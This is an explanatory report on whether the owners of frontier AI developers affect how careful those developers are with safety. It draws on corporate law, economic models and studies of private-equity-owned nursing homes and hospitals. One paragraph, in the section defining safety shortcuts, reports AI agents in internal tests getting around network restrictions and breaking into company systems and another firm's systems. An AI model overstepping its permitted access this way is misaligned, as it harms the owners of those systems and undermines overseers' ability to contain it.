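# Does who owns an AI developer affect how safely it behaves?

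## Owners, investors and safety shortcuts at AI developers

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds some of the most capable AI models of its day. In late 2026 the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their owners have little in common. A nonprofit foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI, and a trust can appoint most of Anthropic's. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. DeepMind belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and a hedge fund finances DeepSeek.

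Whether these differences affect safety is an open question in AI governance. One reason they might is that another month of testing takes time and costs the company money, while much of the harm it might prevent would fall on other people. Economists use the term "externality" for a harm or benefit that falls on people outside a company and does not appear in its accounts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a warning about "serious negative externalities on society" from one company's policy. How much weight a company gives such harm plausibly depends on who makes its decisions and what they stand to gain.

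There are also reasons to expect ownership to have little effect. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, point out that each developer can slow itself but not its competitors, so competition may push all of them in the same direction whoever owns them. Investors may also have less power than people assume. *Determining the power of investors over Frontier AI Labs is strategically important*, an essay from a 2024 research programme, accepts that profit-seeking companies tend to survive longer and attract more capital, but argues that these pressures work on average and over long periods. In the short run, investors regularly fail to stop a company from ruining itself, as the essay illustrates with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. An investor could therefore shape a developer's direction over a decade and still have no say in whether it releases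 a particular model next month.

### Profit rights and control rights

A share in a company usually carries both profit rights and control rights, but the company's founding documents can separate them. Profit rights are a claim to part of what the company earns or is sold for. Control rights let their holder choose directors, approve or block decisions, or dismiss the chief executive.

Suppose a company has 1,000 shares. The founder holds 100 special voting shares with 13.5 votes each, and investors hold the other 900 with one vote each. The founder then has 1,350 of the 2,250 votes, which is 60%, but gets only 10% of the profits. If delaying a model for more tests costs the company $100 million, the founder bears $10 million and the investors bear $90 million. Yet the founder picks the directors, and so ultimately decides whether to delay the model.

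Anthropic's seven founders each owned about 2% of the company but together sought 50.1% of the votes before its initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of its shares to the general public, according to *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’* (Dina, 2026). *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the prospectus gave them that majority on general shareholder matters.

The split can also leave an investor with a large stake but no power to block a decision. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe the start-up FairX, where a venture capital firm held about 15% of the shares and one of three board seats. The firm's director opposed selling the company to Coinbase for almost $280 million, but the two founders on the board outvoted him. Control can move quickly when a company runs short of cash. At Fugues, another start-up they describe,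 new investors put in money on condition that they received 60% of the votes, and the largest earlier investor's ownership fell from 32% to 14%.

### Kinds of owner and what they can do without a vote

Owners can influence a developer in other ways besides formal votes. The table lists the main kinds of owner and funder and the pressure each can apply outside shareholder and board meetings.

| Owner or funder | What it usually holds | Pressure without a vote |
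|---|---|---|
| Founders | Shares, sometimes with extra votes | Threaten to leave and take senior staff along |
| Venture capital: funds that back young companies | Preferred shares, which pay out before ordinary ones, and often a board seat | Stay out of the next funding round, which alarms other investors |
| Private equity: funds that buy whole companies, often with borrowed money, to sell them at a gain after some years | All or most of the shares | Rarely needs any, though its lenders can set conditions on spending |
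| Strategic investors: shareholders that are also suppliers, customers or rivals | A minority stake, sometimes without votes | Restrict computing power, hire away staff, stop selling the developer's models |
| Public shareholders of a listed company, whose shares anyone can buy on a stock exchange | Small stakes | Sell, which lowers the share price and the value of staff pay |
| Foundations | Shares, or a right to appoint directors | Withhold grants, criticise in public |
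| Parent companies | All or most of the shares | Cut budgets or computing power |
| States | Sometimes shares, sometimes a veto | Grant or refuse licences, contracts and export permits |
| Staff with shares | Small stakes or options | Threaten to resign, speak to the press |

Funding a company in stages gives an investor leverage over it between payments. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, paying $15 billion at once. Either an IPO or a milestone redacted in the published filing could oblige Amazon to pay the other $35 billion, according to filings examined by the news site GeekWire. That commitment would lapse if a separate commercial agreement between the two companies ended. SoftBank and Nvidia each planned to pay $30 billion in three installments, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026).

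The contract gave OpenAI a $35 billion reason to go public, but the condition seems to have mattered less in practice. *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* (Lee, 2026) reports that Amazon had paid in full by August for a stake of about 5%. According to *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* (Zhang (张)), Amazon paid before either event had occurred, because a new contract between OpenAI and Microsoft let Amazon supply cloud services. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI put off its IPO in September, but by then Amazon's money no longer depended on it. The clause is therefore evidence of where pressure could come from, but not that anyone gave way to it.

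Computing power is a second source of leverage, since developers need it to train models and serve customers. For *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), staff of the US Federal Trade Commission examined internal documents from three such partnerships. Amazon and Google reportedly held non-voting shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud services and at least $3 billion on Google's. Some partnerships gave the cloud provider a right to consult with the developer's leaders, which the staff found had been used to varying degrees. In at least one, the developer could not release a new model independently until it had launched the model on the partner's cloud, a term that bears directly on release dates.

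A supplier can have influence over a developer without owning shares in it. In May 2026 SpaceX, whose own AI models compete with Anthropic's, leased Anthropic a data centre with roughly 220,000 Nvidia chips. Musk then wrote that SpaceX could "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harmed humanity. Roytburg (2026) noted in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* that the press release did not mention such a right and that it is unclear whether the contract contains it. Even so, a leading developer now relies on equipment that a competitor controls.

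The clearest case of informal power involved staff. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within two days, as Fan and Nguyen recount. Microsoft had no vote on the matter. Staff do not always push in the same direction. Their threat undid a decision by the body responsible for OpenAI's mission, but by October 2026 researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were pressing for more say over safety, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026).

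### Ordinary corporations, public benefit corporations and nonprofit control

Most large US companies are ordinary corporations, many of them formed under Delaware law. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), their directors have traditionally had a duty to maximise value for shareholders. Directors still have room to be cautious, because courts rarely overrule an informed business decision and a costly precaution can usually be defended as protection against lawsuits or a ruined reputation. Precautions are harder to defend when they protect outsiders but bring the company no benefit, even in the long run.

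In August 2013, Delaware added an alternative called the public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose named in its founding charter. OpenAI's commercial arm and Anthropic both have this form. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out this duty and equally important limits on it.

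Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and the plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. An ordinary corporation has no such minimum for shareholders who sue on the company's behalf, according to the legal textbook site Open Casebook. While OpenAI is private, plaintiffs would need shares worth about $17 billion, which is 2% of the roughly $852 billion valuation that Zhang gives. If OpenAI were listed, $2 million would be enough, so an IPO would greatly increase the number of people who could sue. Members of the public who own no shares can still sue over an injury under ordinary law, but not over the board's failure to weigh their interests.

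A shareholder who meets the threshold to sue must then overcome a test that is lenient to directors. Directors meet their duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The company must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to shareholders unless its own rules require publication. Because profit is one of the interests directors must balance, a shareholder could also sue on the ground that the board gave safety too much weight. The corporate form mostly protects directors who want to be careful and does little to compel those who don't.

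Under nonprofit control, a body that may not pay out profits to owners appoints the directors of a for-profit company. This can be combined with the public benefit form, as at OpenAI. Stokel-Walker describes how OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove every director. State attorneys general, who supervise charities in the United States, can hold the nonprofit to its purpose, whereas the Delaware subchapter gives the public no such enforcer. The arrangement's weakness is that the same people can sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, where it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

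### What counts as a safety shortcut

A safety shortcut is a decision to save time or money by skipping or weakening a precaution that the developer knew of and could have taken. For example, managers might give a testing team one week instead of the six it asked for because a rival is about to launch. Or a company that promised to publish a safety report with each new model might publish it a month late, when users already depend on the model and outside experts can no longer influence the release. Dropping a commitment can also be a shortcut, depending on the developer's reason, which outsiders usually cannot see. A developer that deletes a promise to pause at a certain level of danger is taking a shortcut if it does so because a model is approaching that level, but not if it does so because research has shown that pausing would be useless.

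Safety shortcuts and lawbreaking often coincide, but they are different. In early 2026 Grok, the chatbot of Musk's AI company, produced at least 1.8 million sexualised depictions of women in nine days, and a European Union spokesman called the output illegal, as Euronews (2026) reported. Whether the company took a shortcut depends on what it knew beforehand and which filters it chose not to use. A developer can also halve its testing without breaking the law, since few laws prescribe how long to test.

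An honest mistake is hard to distinguish from a safety shortcut. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the company's systems and those of another firm, Hugging Face. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. This was a mistake if they investigated the traffic and drew the wrong conclusion, but a shortcut if a manager refused a proposed investigation to keep to a schedule. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest judging the decision rather than its outcome, by asking whether those in charge disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and avoided retaliating against the critic. The test is sensible, but it needs internal records that developers seldom publish.

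Some harm would occur under even the most careful owner because it comes from risks nobody knew of, such as a dangerous ability that no researcher had described and no test could have found. But a company that declines to run an available test because it fears the result is taking a shortcut, even if it never learns of the risk.

### Evidence from other industries

There are too few frontier AI developers to determine statistically whether ownership affects safety. They also differ in size, age, leadership and product, and no public body keeps a complete record of their accidents. By contrast, there are thousands of nursing homes and mines, with several decades of inspections. Many changed owners while the building, the work and the neighbourhood stayed the same. Their fines, injuries and deaths can be used to measure safety shortcuts indirectly, because weaker precautions should lead to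 more of all three.

Evidence from older industries is a limited guide to AI developers. Fines depend on how often inspectors visit as well as on how owners behave, and a death may result from bad luck. Mine injuries are frequent enough to count, whereas the AI harms that worry researchers most are rare or have yet to happen. A mine's owner also pays for part of the damage through compensation and lost production. An AI developer might pay for only a small part of a very large harm, in which case the older industries would understate the temptation to take safety shortcuts. However, AI developers race each other to build new technology, and nursing homes do not. If that race causes most of the shortcuts at AI developers, ownership could matter less there than it does in health care.

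A study of ownership also has to account for selection, because certain owners may be drawn to companies that are already careful or careless, rather than making them so. If more residents die in nursing homes owned by private equity funds, the funds may have cut staff, or they may have bought homes whose residents were already sicker. Similarly, founders of AI companies may choose an unusual legal form because they already worry about safety, in which case their company's good conduct would tell us little about the effect of the form.

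Difference-in-differences is one remedy. It compares the change in a group that got a new owner with the change over the same period in a group that did not. Suppose, using invented figures, that yearly deaths per 1,000 residents rise from 50 to 58 in homes that a fund buys and from 48 to 51 in homes that keep their owner. The estimated effect of the purchase is the difference between the two increases, 8 minus 3, or 5 deaths per 1,000. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, including the higher starting death rate in the purchased homes. The estimate is wrong if deaths in those homes would have risen faster even without the sale, so good studies check whether the two groups had parallel trends beforehand.

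An instrumental variable is something that affects which owner a person or company ends up with, but affects the outcome in no other way. Distance can serve as one for nursing homes, because patients tend to choose a home nearby. Suppose 30% of patients who live close to a fund's home go there, compared with 10% of those who live far away, and that 5.2% of the first group die within some months, compared with 5.0% of the second. Among patients who live close, the share in the fund's home is 20 percentage points higher and the death rate is 0.2 points higher. Dividing 0.2 by 0.20 gives an estimated one-point increase in the death rate for patients who go to the fund's home because they live close to it. The estimate doesn't cover patients who would have chosen the same home wherever they lived. It is wrong if funds tend to buy homes in towns with poor hospitals, because patients who live close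 to a fund's home would then also be more likely to live near a poor hospital, which could affect their survival.

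## Why an owner's position could change how careful a company is

A comparison of mines or nursing homes before and after a sale can show that harm rose under a new kind of owner, but not why it rose. The reason matters here, because a pattern from nursing homes should carry over to AI developers only if its cause is present there too. Economists and lawyers have proposed several causes. Most of them fit into a single inequality, the shortcut condition, though none of their theories uses it in exactly this form. A decision-maker gains by dropping a precaution when

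s × c > (b + a) × d × H

On the left, c is the money saved by dropping the precaution and s is the share of it that the decision-maker keeps. On the right, d is the added chance of harm and H is the size of the harm in money, so d × H is the expected harm. b is the share of the harm that the decision-maker will have to pay for, and a is the weight they give to harm to others. Someone with an a of 0.15 minds $100 of such harm as much as losing $15 of their own. The decision depends on the decision-maker's own estimate of each quantity, so an owner who believes a model is harmless will put d near zero and skip the tests without guilt.

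Suppose that further tests of a new model cost $100 million, and that skipping them adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. Skipping the tests then adds $500 million of expected harm, five times their cost, so society is better off if the developer runs them. The table shows when running them also benefits the decision-maker. All the figures are invented.

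| Position of the decision-maker | Gain from dropping the tests | Cost of dropping them | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the whole saving, pays for a tenth of the harm, ignores the rest (s = 1, b = 0.1, a = 0) | $100 million | $50 million | Dropped |
| Keeps 30% of the saving (s = 0.3) | $30 million | $50 million | Kept |
| Keeps the whole saving but cares somewhat about others (s = 1, a = 0.15) | $100 million | $125 million | Kept |
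| Keeps 30%, but the company can pay at most $2 billion | $30 million | $20 million | Dropped |
| Keeps 30%, but a rival's launch raises the saving to $400 million | $120 million | $50 million | Dropped |

The second row assumes that the decision-maker keeps only 30% of the saving but bears the full $50 million cost. An ordinary shareholder with 30% of the company would also bear only 30% of the cost, so they would weigh a $30 million saving against a $15 million cost and drop the tests. A small claim on profits therefore makes people careful only if an accident would also make them lose something they cannot share with other owners, such as their job, reputation, liberty or peace of mind. A founder with 60% of the votes and 10% of the profits is not necessarily more careful than one who owns everything.

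### Who keeps the savings

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) asks when a government should run a service itself and when it should pay a private company to do so, using prisons as the main example. The argument starts from uncontractible quality, meaning care that no contract can specify well enough for a court to check. A prison contract can fix the number of guards, for instance, but not how well they handle a fight.

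Suppose a prison manager could find a way to save $10 million that would do $8 million of damage to prisoners and the public. The idea is worth $2 million to society, so finding it justifies at most $2 million of effort. A private contractor who owns the prison needs no permission and keeps the full $10 million, so they would look too hard for savings, putting in up to $10 million of effort. A public manager needs the government's approval, and the two bargain over the $2 million left after the damage. The manager gets at most half of that, so they would put in no more than $1 million of effort, which is less than the idea could justify.

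In the shortcut condition, the private owner has s = 1 and b = 0 for everything the contract leaves out. To keep the model simple, Hart and colleagues assume that a saving is always worth at least as much as the damage it does. Skipping the AI tests is worse than that assumption allows, because it saves $100 million and does $500 million of expected harm. A private owner who ignores the harm would still skip them.

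Private owners do not always provide worse quality in this model, because they also have more reason to think of improvements. They can bargain for a higher price in return, whereas a government can take a public manager's idea and replace the manager. State ownership is clearly better only if the harm from cost-cutting is nearly as large as the savings and private owners have no large advantage in improving the service. Frontier AI may well meet the first condition but is unlikely to meet the second, since developers compete mainly by improving their models.

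Competition weakens the case against private owners. If customers can judge quality and go elsewhere, a company that cuts corners has to accept a lower price, and so pays for the damage. This protects customers but not the outsiders who would suffer from an AI accident. The model's basic version also assumes a government that serves the public. Hart and colleagues point out that corrupt politicians may privatise too much, because buyers will pay bribes, while politicians who trade jobs for votes may privatise too little. A state owner's value of *a* could be as low as any other owner's. Regulation doesn't fully remove the problem either, because a rule is itself a kind of incomplete contract. A law can require a developer to test a model before release, but it can hardly specify how hard the testers must look for faults.

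### Owners who may not take the profits

Nonprofit status is a way to lower s. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) recounts the classic explanation of why it might help, which the legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave in 1980. Patients and parents often cannot judge the hospital or school they are paying for, a problem Hansmann called contract failure. They therefore have more reason to trust a provider whose managers are not allowed to keep what they save by cheating.

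Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, model how nonprofit status can improve quality. In their model, a founder chooses the quality of a service after the customer has paid. The founder of an ordinary company can take any surplus as cash, but the founder of a nonprofit can take it only as perks, such as a better office or longer holidays, which are worth less to them. Poor quality also hurts the founder in a non-financial way, either because it damages their reputation or because they care about the customers. Nonprofit status reduces the founder's gain from skimping but doesn't reduce this harm, so the nonprofit delivers better quality even if its founder is no kinder than anyone else.

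In the AI example, the founder's decision can depend on that personal cost. Suppose the founder's a is 0.05, which adds $25 million to the cost of dropping the tests. In an ordinary company, the founder compares $100 million with $75 million and drops them. In a nonprofit where a dollar of company money is worth 30 cents to the founder, the saving is worth $30 million and the company's $50 million bill counts as $15 million, but the founder's concern still counts for the full $25 million. The founder then compares $30 million with $40 million and keeps the tests. If a were zero, the founder would drop the tests under either legal form, because nonprofit status can give more weight to an existing concern for others or for one's reputation but can't create that concern.

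The model has several limits. A founder gains from the nonprofit form because customers who fear being cheated will pay more. Bystanders who fear an AI accident aren't paying customers, so the founder has less financial reason to protect them. The promise also holds only if the founder cannot later convert the organisation into an ordinary company and take the profits. And Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit, because a founder can enjoy only so much in perks. The pressure to abandon the form should therefore be greatest at the most successful AI developers.

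A more basic objection is that nonprofit managers may be lax. Careful work is tiring, and a ban on paying out profits does not stop a manager from skimping on it to gain leisure. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues on this ground that nonprofit and for-profit providers will both cheat and that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. Hansmann had already conceded, in a passage Holmen quotes, that nonprofits may hand out some of their earnings through inflated salaries and perks. The objection is strongest for precautions that mainly take effort, such as reading test results closely. It is weaker for costly delays, because a manager gains little leisure by launching a product early.

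Nonprofits also lack shareholders who could discipline a lazy manager. Hwang and Lund nevertheless find them thriving in industries where customers can easily judge the product, such as beer and furniture, and suggest that a specific and sincere purpose can direct and motivate staff in place of shareholders. Success in brewing shows that such companies can be well run, but it is weak evidence about how they treat outsiders. Hwang and Lund count Anthropic among these enterprises because a trust was set up to control it. However, Anthropic's shareholders can still receive its profits, so the trust changes who makes decisions without removing the investors' financial interest.

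### Harm that the company never pays for

The b of 0.1 in the example may be too high. Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, note that at least twelve companies settled lawsuits over opioid painkillers for more than $65 billion in total, about 4% of what the epidemic costs the United States in a single year. The epidemic has lasted many years, so the companies paid for an even smaller share of the total harm. With a b of 0.04, the expected bill for skipping the AI tests would fall from $50 million to $20 million.

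Even a court trying to make a company pay for all the harm it caused could not collect more than the company has. Shavell (1986) analysed the consequences in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000. By the same logic, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on its safety.

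In the model, a company chooses how much to spend on care, x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x). If the company can pay for all the harm, L, it minimises x + p(x) × L, which is also best for society. If its assets, y, are smaller than L, it minimises x + p(x) × y instead and takes less care. With few enough assets, it takes none. The fourth row of the table shows this. A tenth of $50 billion is $5 billion, but a company that can pay only $2 billion has an expected bill of 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million.

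The problem is milder if the company is liable only when it was negligent, because proper care then removes the whole bill. Suppose the chance of an accident is 2% with the tests and 3% without them. If the company must pay for any accident, the tests reduce its expected bill by $20 million, from $60 million to $40 million. If it must pay only when it skipped the tests, running them reduces the expected bill from $60 million to zero. A decision-maker who keeps 30% of the saving would then run them. But a court has to establish what proper care would have been, which is hard in such a new field.

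A rich parent company increases the amount victims can collect only if courts can reach its assets, since shareholders ordinarily lose no more than they invested. One remedy Shavell discusses is making parents or large shareholders liable, which works to the extent that they have money at stake and can control the company. Debt reduces what victims can collect if lenders have first claim on the assets. Compulsory insurance helps if the insurer can see how careful the company is and set the premium accordingly. Otherwise it can make the company less careful. A utility with $200 million of its own and a $1 billion policy, for example, may have less reason to pay for extra inspections than one with no policy.

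How far this applies to AI developers depends on the size of the accident. A company as valuable as OpenAI has far more than $2 billion to lose, which gives its owners a reason for caution that the owners of a small start-up lack. But much of that value rests on expected profits and could vanish after a serious accident, before any victim had collected compensation. The worst accidents that AI researchers worry about would cause more damage than any company is worth.

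### How a company can lose its concern for others

*Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) starts from the observation that most shareholders are ordinary people who care about more than money. In its model, a company chooses between a clean and a dirty way of working. A shareholder votes for the clean way if the weight they put on the damage is greater than the extra profit from the dirty way divided by the damage it does. Suppose the clean way earns $100 and does no damage, while the dirty way earns $150 and does $60 of damage. The extra profit is $50, so only a shareholder with a weight above 50/60, or five sixths, votes for the clean way. Skipping the AI tests does far more damage for each dollar saved. Even if the company never had to pay for any of that damage, a shareholder with a weight above 100/500, or 0.2, would vote to run the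 tests.

A company can turn dirty even if all its shareholders would vote to keep it clean. Hart and Zingales call this amoral drift. Suppose the clean company is worth $100 per share, and a bidder who cares only about money sees that it would be worth $150 if it were dirty. The bidder offers $120 and announces that, if the bid succeeds, anyone who refused will have to sell at $110. Each small shareholder thinks their own decision almost certainly won't decide the outcome, so they feel no responsibility for it. If the bid succeeds, they get $120 instead of $110. If it fails, they still get $120 and can buy back in at $100. Everyone sells, and the bidder makes $30 per share by turning the company dirty.

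Nobody has a matching reason to clean up a dirty company, because a well-meaning bidder would have to pay $150 for shares that are worth $100 once the company is clean. The model therefore predicts that widely held companies will give less weight to outsiders than closely held ones. *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms* (Shive and Forster, 2019) partly supports this prediction. It found lower greenhouse gas emissions at independent private firms than at listed ones, but not at those owned by private equity.

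The takeover mechanism is weaker than it once was. Delaware courts have made it hard to threaten holdouts with a much lower price, and boards have defences that in effect force a bidder to win a vote first. Hart and Zingales accept this, but think some drift continues because directors wrongly believe they have a duty to maximise the share price. A founder can resist this drift with special voting shares or by placing a large block of shares in a foundation. Special voting shares preserve a founder's concern for others only if the founder has some, and they also protect a founder who has none (a = 0) from shareholders who care more.

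Takeover bids also cannot explain drift toward profit at a private company, because outsiders cannot freely buy its shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that at AI developers the pressure comes from scarce staff and the suppliers of computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic reduced their shareholders' power but gave these two groups claims on future profits. Both groups can be as keen on profit as shareholders, and they are harder to replace. The chapter's main evidence is the staff revolt that returned Sam Altman to OpenAI in 2023. The revolt fits this argument but does not prove it, because employees may also have acted out of loyalty to Altman or distrust of the board.

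Competition can lead even a well-meaning owner to take shortcuts on safety, and some people think it makes ownership irrelevant. In the last row of the table, a competitor's launch raises c to $400 million because a delay now loses customers as well as time. Competition can also lower d, because the developer's shortcut adds less to the total danger if a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is acceptable to do harm that others would otherwise do.

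They also show that competition can have the opposite effect. Suppose a company can make a million units at $60 each with the dirty method or $80 each with the clean one. At a price of $100, choosing the clean method sacrifices $20 million in profit. If competition pushes the price down to $70, the dirty method earns only $10 million and the clean one loses money, so an owner who refuses to use the dirty method closes the business and gives up just $10 million. Refusing therefore costs the owner less when fierce competition has left little profit to lose. AI developers probably have much more to lose, since many of their investors expect the winners to earn enormous profits later.

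### Investors who own the whole market

Large funds often hold shares in nearly every listed company, so harm that one company causes but doesn't pay for may fall on others that the same fund owns. Suppose a fund owns 5% of every listed company, including an AI developer, and that $20 billion of the $50 billion of damage would fall on other listed companies. If the developer skips its tests, the fund gains 5% of $100 million, or $5 million. But its share of the damage to those other companies would be $1 billion, and 1% of that is an expected loss of $10 million, so the fund should want the tests. An investor with 5% of the developer and no other shares would gain the same $5 million but lose only 5% of the developer's expected bill, or $2.5 million, so it would want the developer to skip the tests.

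Such a fund also has less reason to encourage a race. In the rivalry example, if $300 million of the $400 million at stake would go to a competitor, a fund with equal stakes in both companies gets that part back through the competitor. Hart and Zingales mention this benefit briefly when they review earlier theories, noting that managers who served diversified shareholders would avoid some failures of coordination between companies. The same managers might also stop competing on price, and so act like a monopoly without making an illegal agreement.

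The argument is weakest for the most serious harms, such as deaths, lost privacy and political upheaval, because these affect a fund's returns only where they reduce companies' profits. Diversified investors would also gain if AI made other companies more productive, so they might prefer a faster release to a safer one.

A practical objection is that diversified investors rarely use their votes in this way. A fund that studies a developer's safety tests and campaigns for better ones pays for all of that work, while every other investor shares the benefit. Two findings suggest that large funds may still restrain companies. Shive and Forster found lower emissions at listed firms with more mutual fund ownership, though they treat this only as indicative, and funds may simply prefer cleaner firms. Chen and Wittry found more safety violations at coal producers after political mandates forced two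 large public funds to sell their shares. They explain this by saying the funds had monitored managers closely, which is different from protecting the rest of a portfolio. Either way, funds have little power over a developer whose founders hold most of the votes.

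## Nursing homes and hospitals bought by profit-seeking owners

Unlike an investor who owns a little of everything, a private equity fund usually controls a whole company for three to seven years before selling it. The fund's managers receive about 20% of the increase in value, and the company has to repay what the fund borrowed to buy it. In the shortcut condition, the fund has a high s, and some of the harm from a damaged reputation will fall on the next owner.

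The Carlyle Group bought the nursing home chain HCR ManorCare in 2007 for about $6.3 billion, roughly three quarters of it borrowed. Four years later Carlyle sold the chain's buildings for $6.1 billion, and the homes had to start paying rent. By 2018 the chain could not pay its rent and interest, and it went bankrupt. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examined whether purchases like this one harm patients.

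### Deaths in nursing homes

The study used the records of 4.2 million patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people over 65. The patients entered a nursing home between 2005 and 2016, usually to recover for a few weeks after a hospital stay. Private equity funds bought 1,674 of the homes in 128 deals. Gupta and colleagues left out nonprofit homes, so the results compare private equity with other for-profit owners.

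Funds tended to buy larger, urban homes with lower quality ratings. To keep this from distorting the result, Gupta and colleagues used difference-in-differences, tracking the same homes before and after purchase. As a check, they reran the analysis as if each purchase had happened three years earlier. They found almost no effect on deaths, so the homes do not seem to have been getting worse before they were bought.

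After a purchase, the share of a nursing home's new patients who had dementia fell by 1.6 percentage points, from a typical level of 17%. The homes had a financial reason to prefer healthier patients. Medicare paid a set amount per day, and its adjustments for sicker patients covered only a fraction of their extra cost. It also paid more for physical therapy, which healthier patients tolerate better. But the data cannot show whether the homes turned sicker patients away or whether patients and hospitals began choosing different homes.

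Admitting healthier patients can hide a decline in care. Suppose 18 of every 100 patients die under the old owner. The new owner admits healthier people, of whom only 16 in every 100 would have died under the old standard of care, but worse care kills two more. The death rate is still 18%, so simply comparing the rates before and after the sale would not reveal the harm.

Adjusting for age and recorded illnesses solves only part of this problem, because records miss much of what makes a patient frail. With those adjustments alone, the death rate during the stay or the following 90 days was 0.3 percentage points higher in fund-owned homes, or 2% of the average rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore used an instrument, each patient's distance to the nearest fund-owned home minus the distance to the nearest other home. In the half of patients who lived relatively close to a fund-owned home, 24%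 went to one, compared with 4% in the other half. The two halves were almost identical in age, sex and illness. By this method, going to a fund-owned home raised the chance of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11% of the average rate. That would mean about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

The second estimate is more than six times the first, and its margin of error runs from about 0.6 to 3.3 points. It covers patients who choose a home because it is close, and they may be more vulnerable than those who shop around. A further calculation, which needs stronger statistical assumptions, put the effect on the average patient at 2.3 points, although some patients may have done slightly better under private equity. Both methods suggest that deaths increased, but it is much less certain by how much.

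### Where the money went

Nursing assistants and licensed practical nurses, who do most of the washing, lifting and feeding, spent about five minutes less per patient per day after a purchase, a cut of roughly 3%. Time from registered nurses, the most highly trained group, rose by about 10%. Regulators watch the number of registered nurses closely, and a home needs enough of them to qualify for Medicare payments. The homes' rating in inspections, which check things like whether drugs are stored properly and surfaces disinfected, fell by 0.08 on a scale from one to five. The homes that depended most on Medicare accounted for the whole decline.

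These cuts explain only some of the deaths. Gupta and colleagues use earlier research on staffing to calculate that the lost hours would raise mortality by about 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of the estimate based on distance. The rest might come from kinds of neglect that no record captures, or the distance estimate might be too high.

After the purchases, the homes paid more to owners, landlords and lenders. Management fees, which funds charge the companies they own, rose by about 6%, rent by 77% and interest by 224%. The homes' reported profit did not change, so an inspector who looked only at profit would have missed the higher payments. Staffing and ratings fell most at homes that had large financial liabilities before the purchase, which suggests debt was part of the cause.

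Gupta and colleagues cite two other studies of nursing homes with less negative results. Huang and Bowblis used a similar distance method to study five chains in Ohio and found little evidence of worse quality for long-stay residents, though they did not examine deaths. Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta found that private equity increased nursing time where many homes competed and reduced it where few did, which fits Hart and colleagues' prediction about competition.

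### Hospitals under private equity

*Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity* (Kannan, Bruch and Song, 2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity funds had bought with 259 similar hospitals, for up to three years before and after the purchase. Preventable harms to patients in hospital rose by 25% relative to the comparison hospitals, or 4.6 more cases per 10,000 stays. Falls increased by 27%. Bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes into large veins, increased by 38% even though the hospitals inserted 16% fewer lines.

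Deaths in hospital fell slightly, but the patients had become somewhat younger and the hospitals transferred more of them elsewhere. By thirty days after discharge, the difference in deaths had disappeared. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health*, also found a change in who was treated. After 66 purchases, the hospitals' share of births covered by Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, fell by 12%.

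A later study by Kannan's team found that emergency department deaths rose by seven per 10,000 visits, from 52, after private equity firms bought hospitals, according to Miller's *Deaths Rose in Emergency Rooms After Hospitals Were Acquired by Private Equity*. These hospitals had cut spending on emergency department salaries by 18% compared with other hospitals. They made similar cuts in intensive care, but deaths there did not change significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. The hospitals were also transferring more of their sickest patients elsewhere, which could have hidden an effect.

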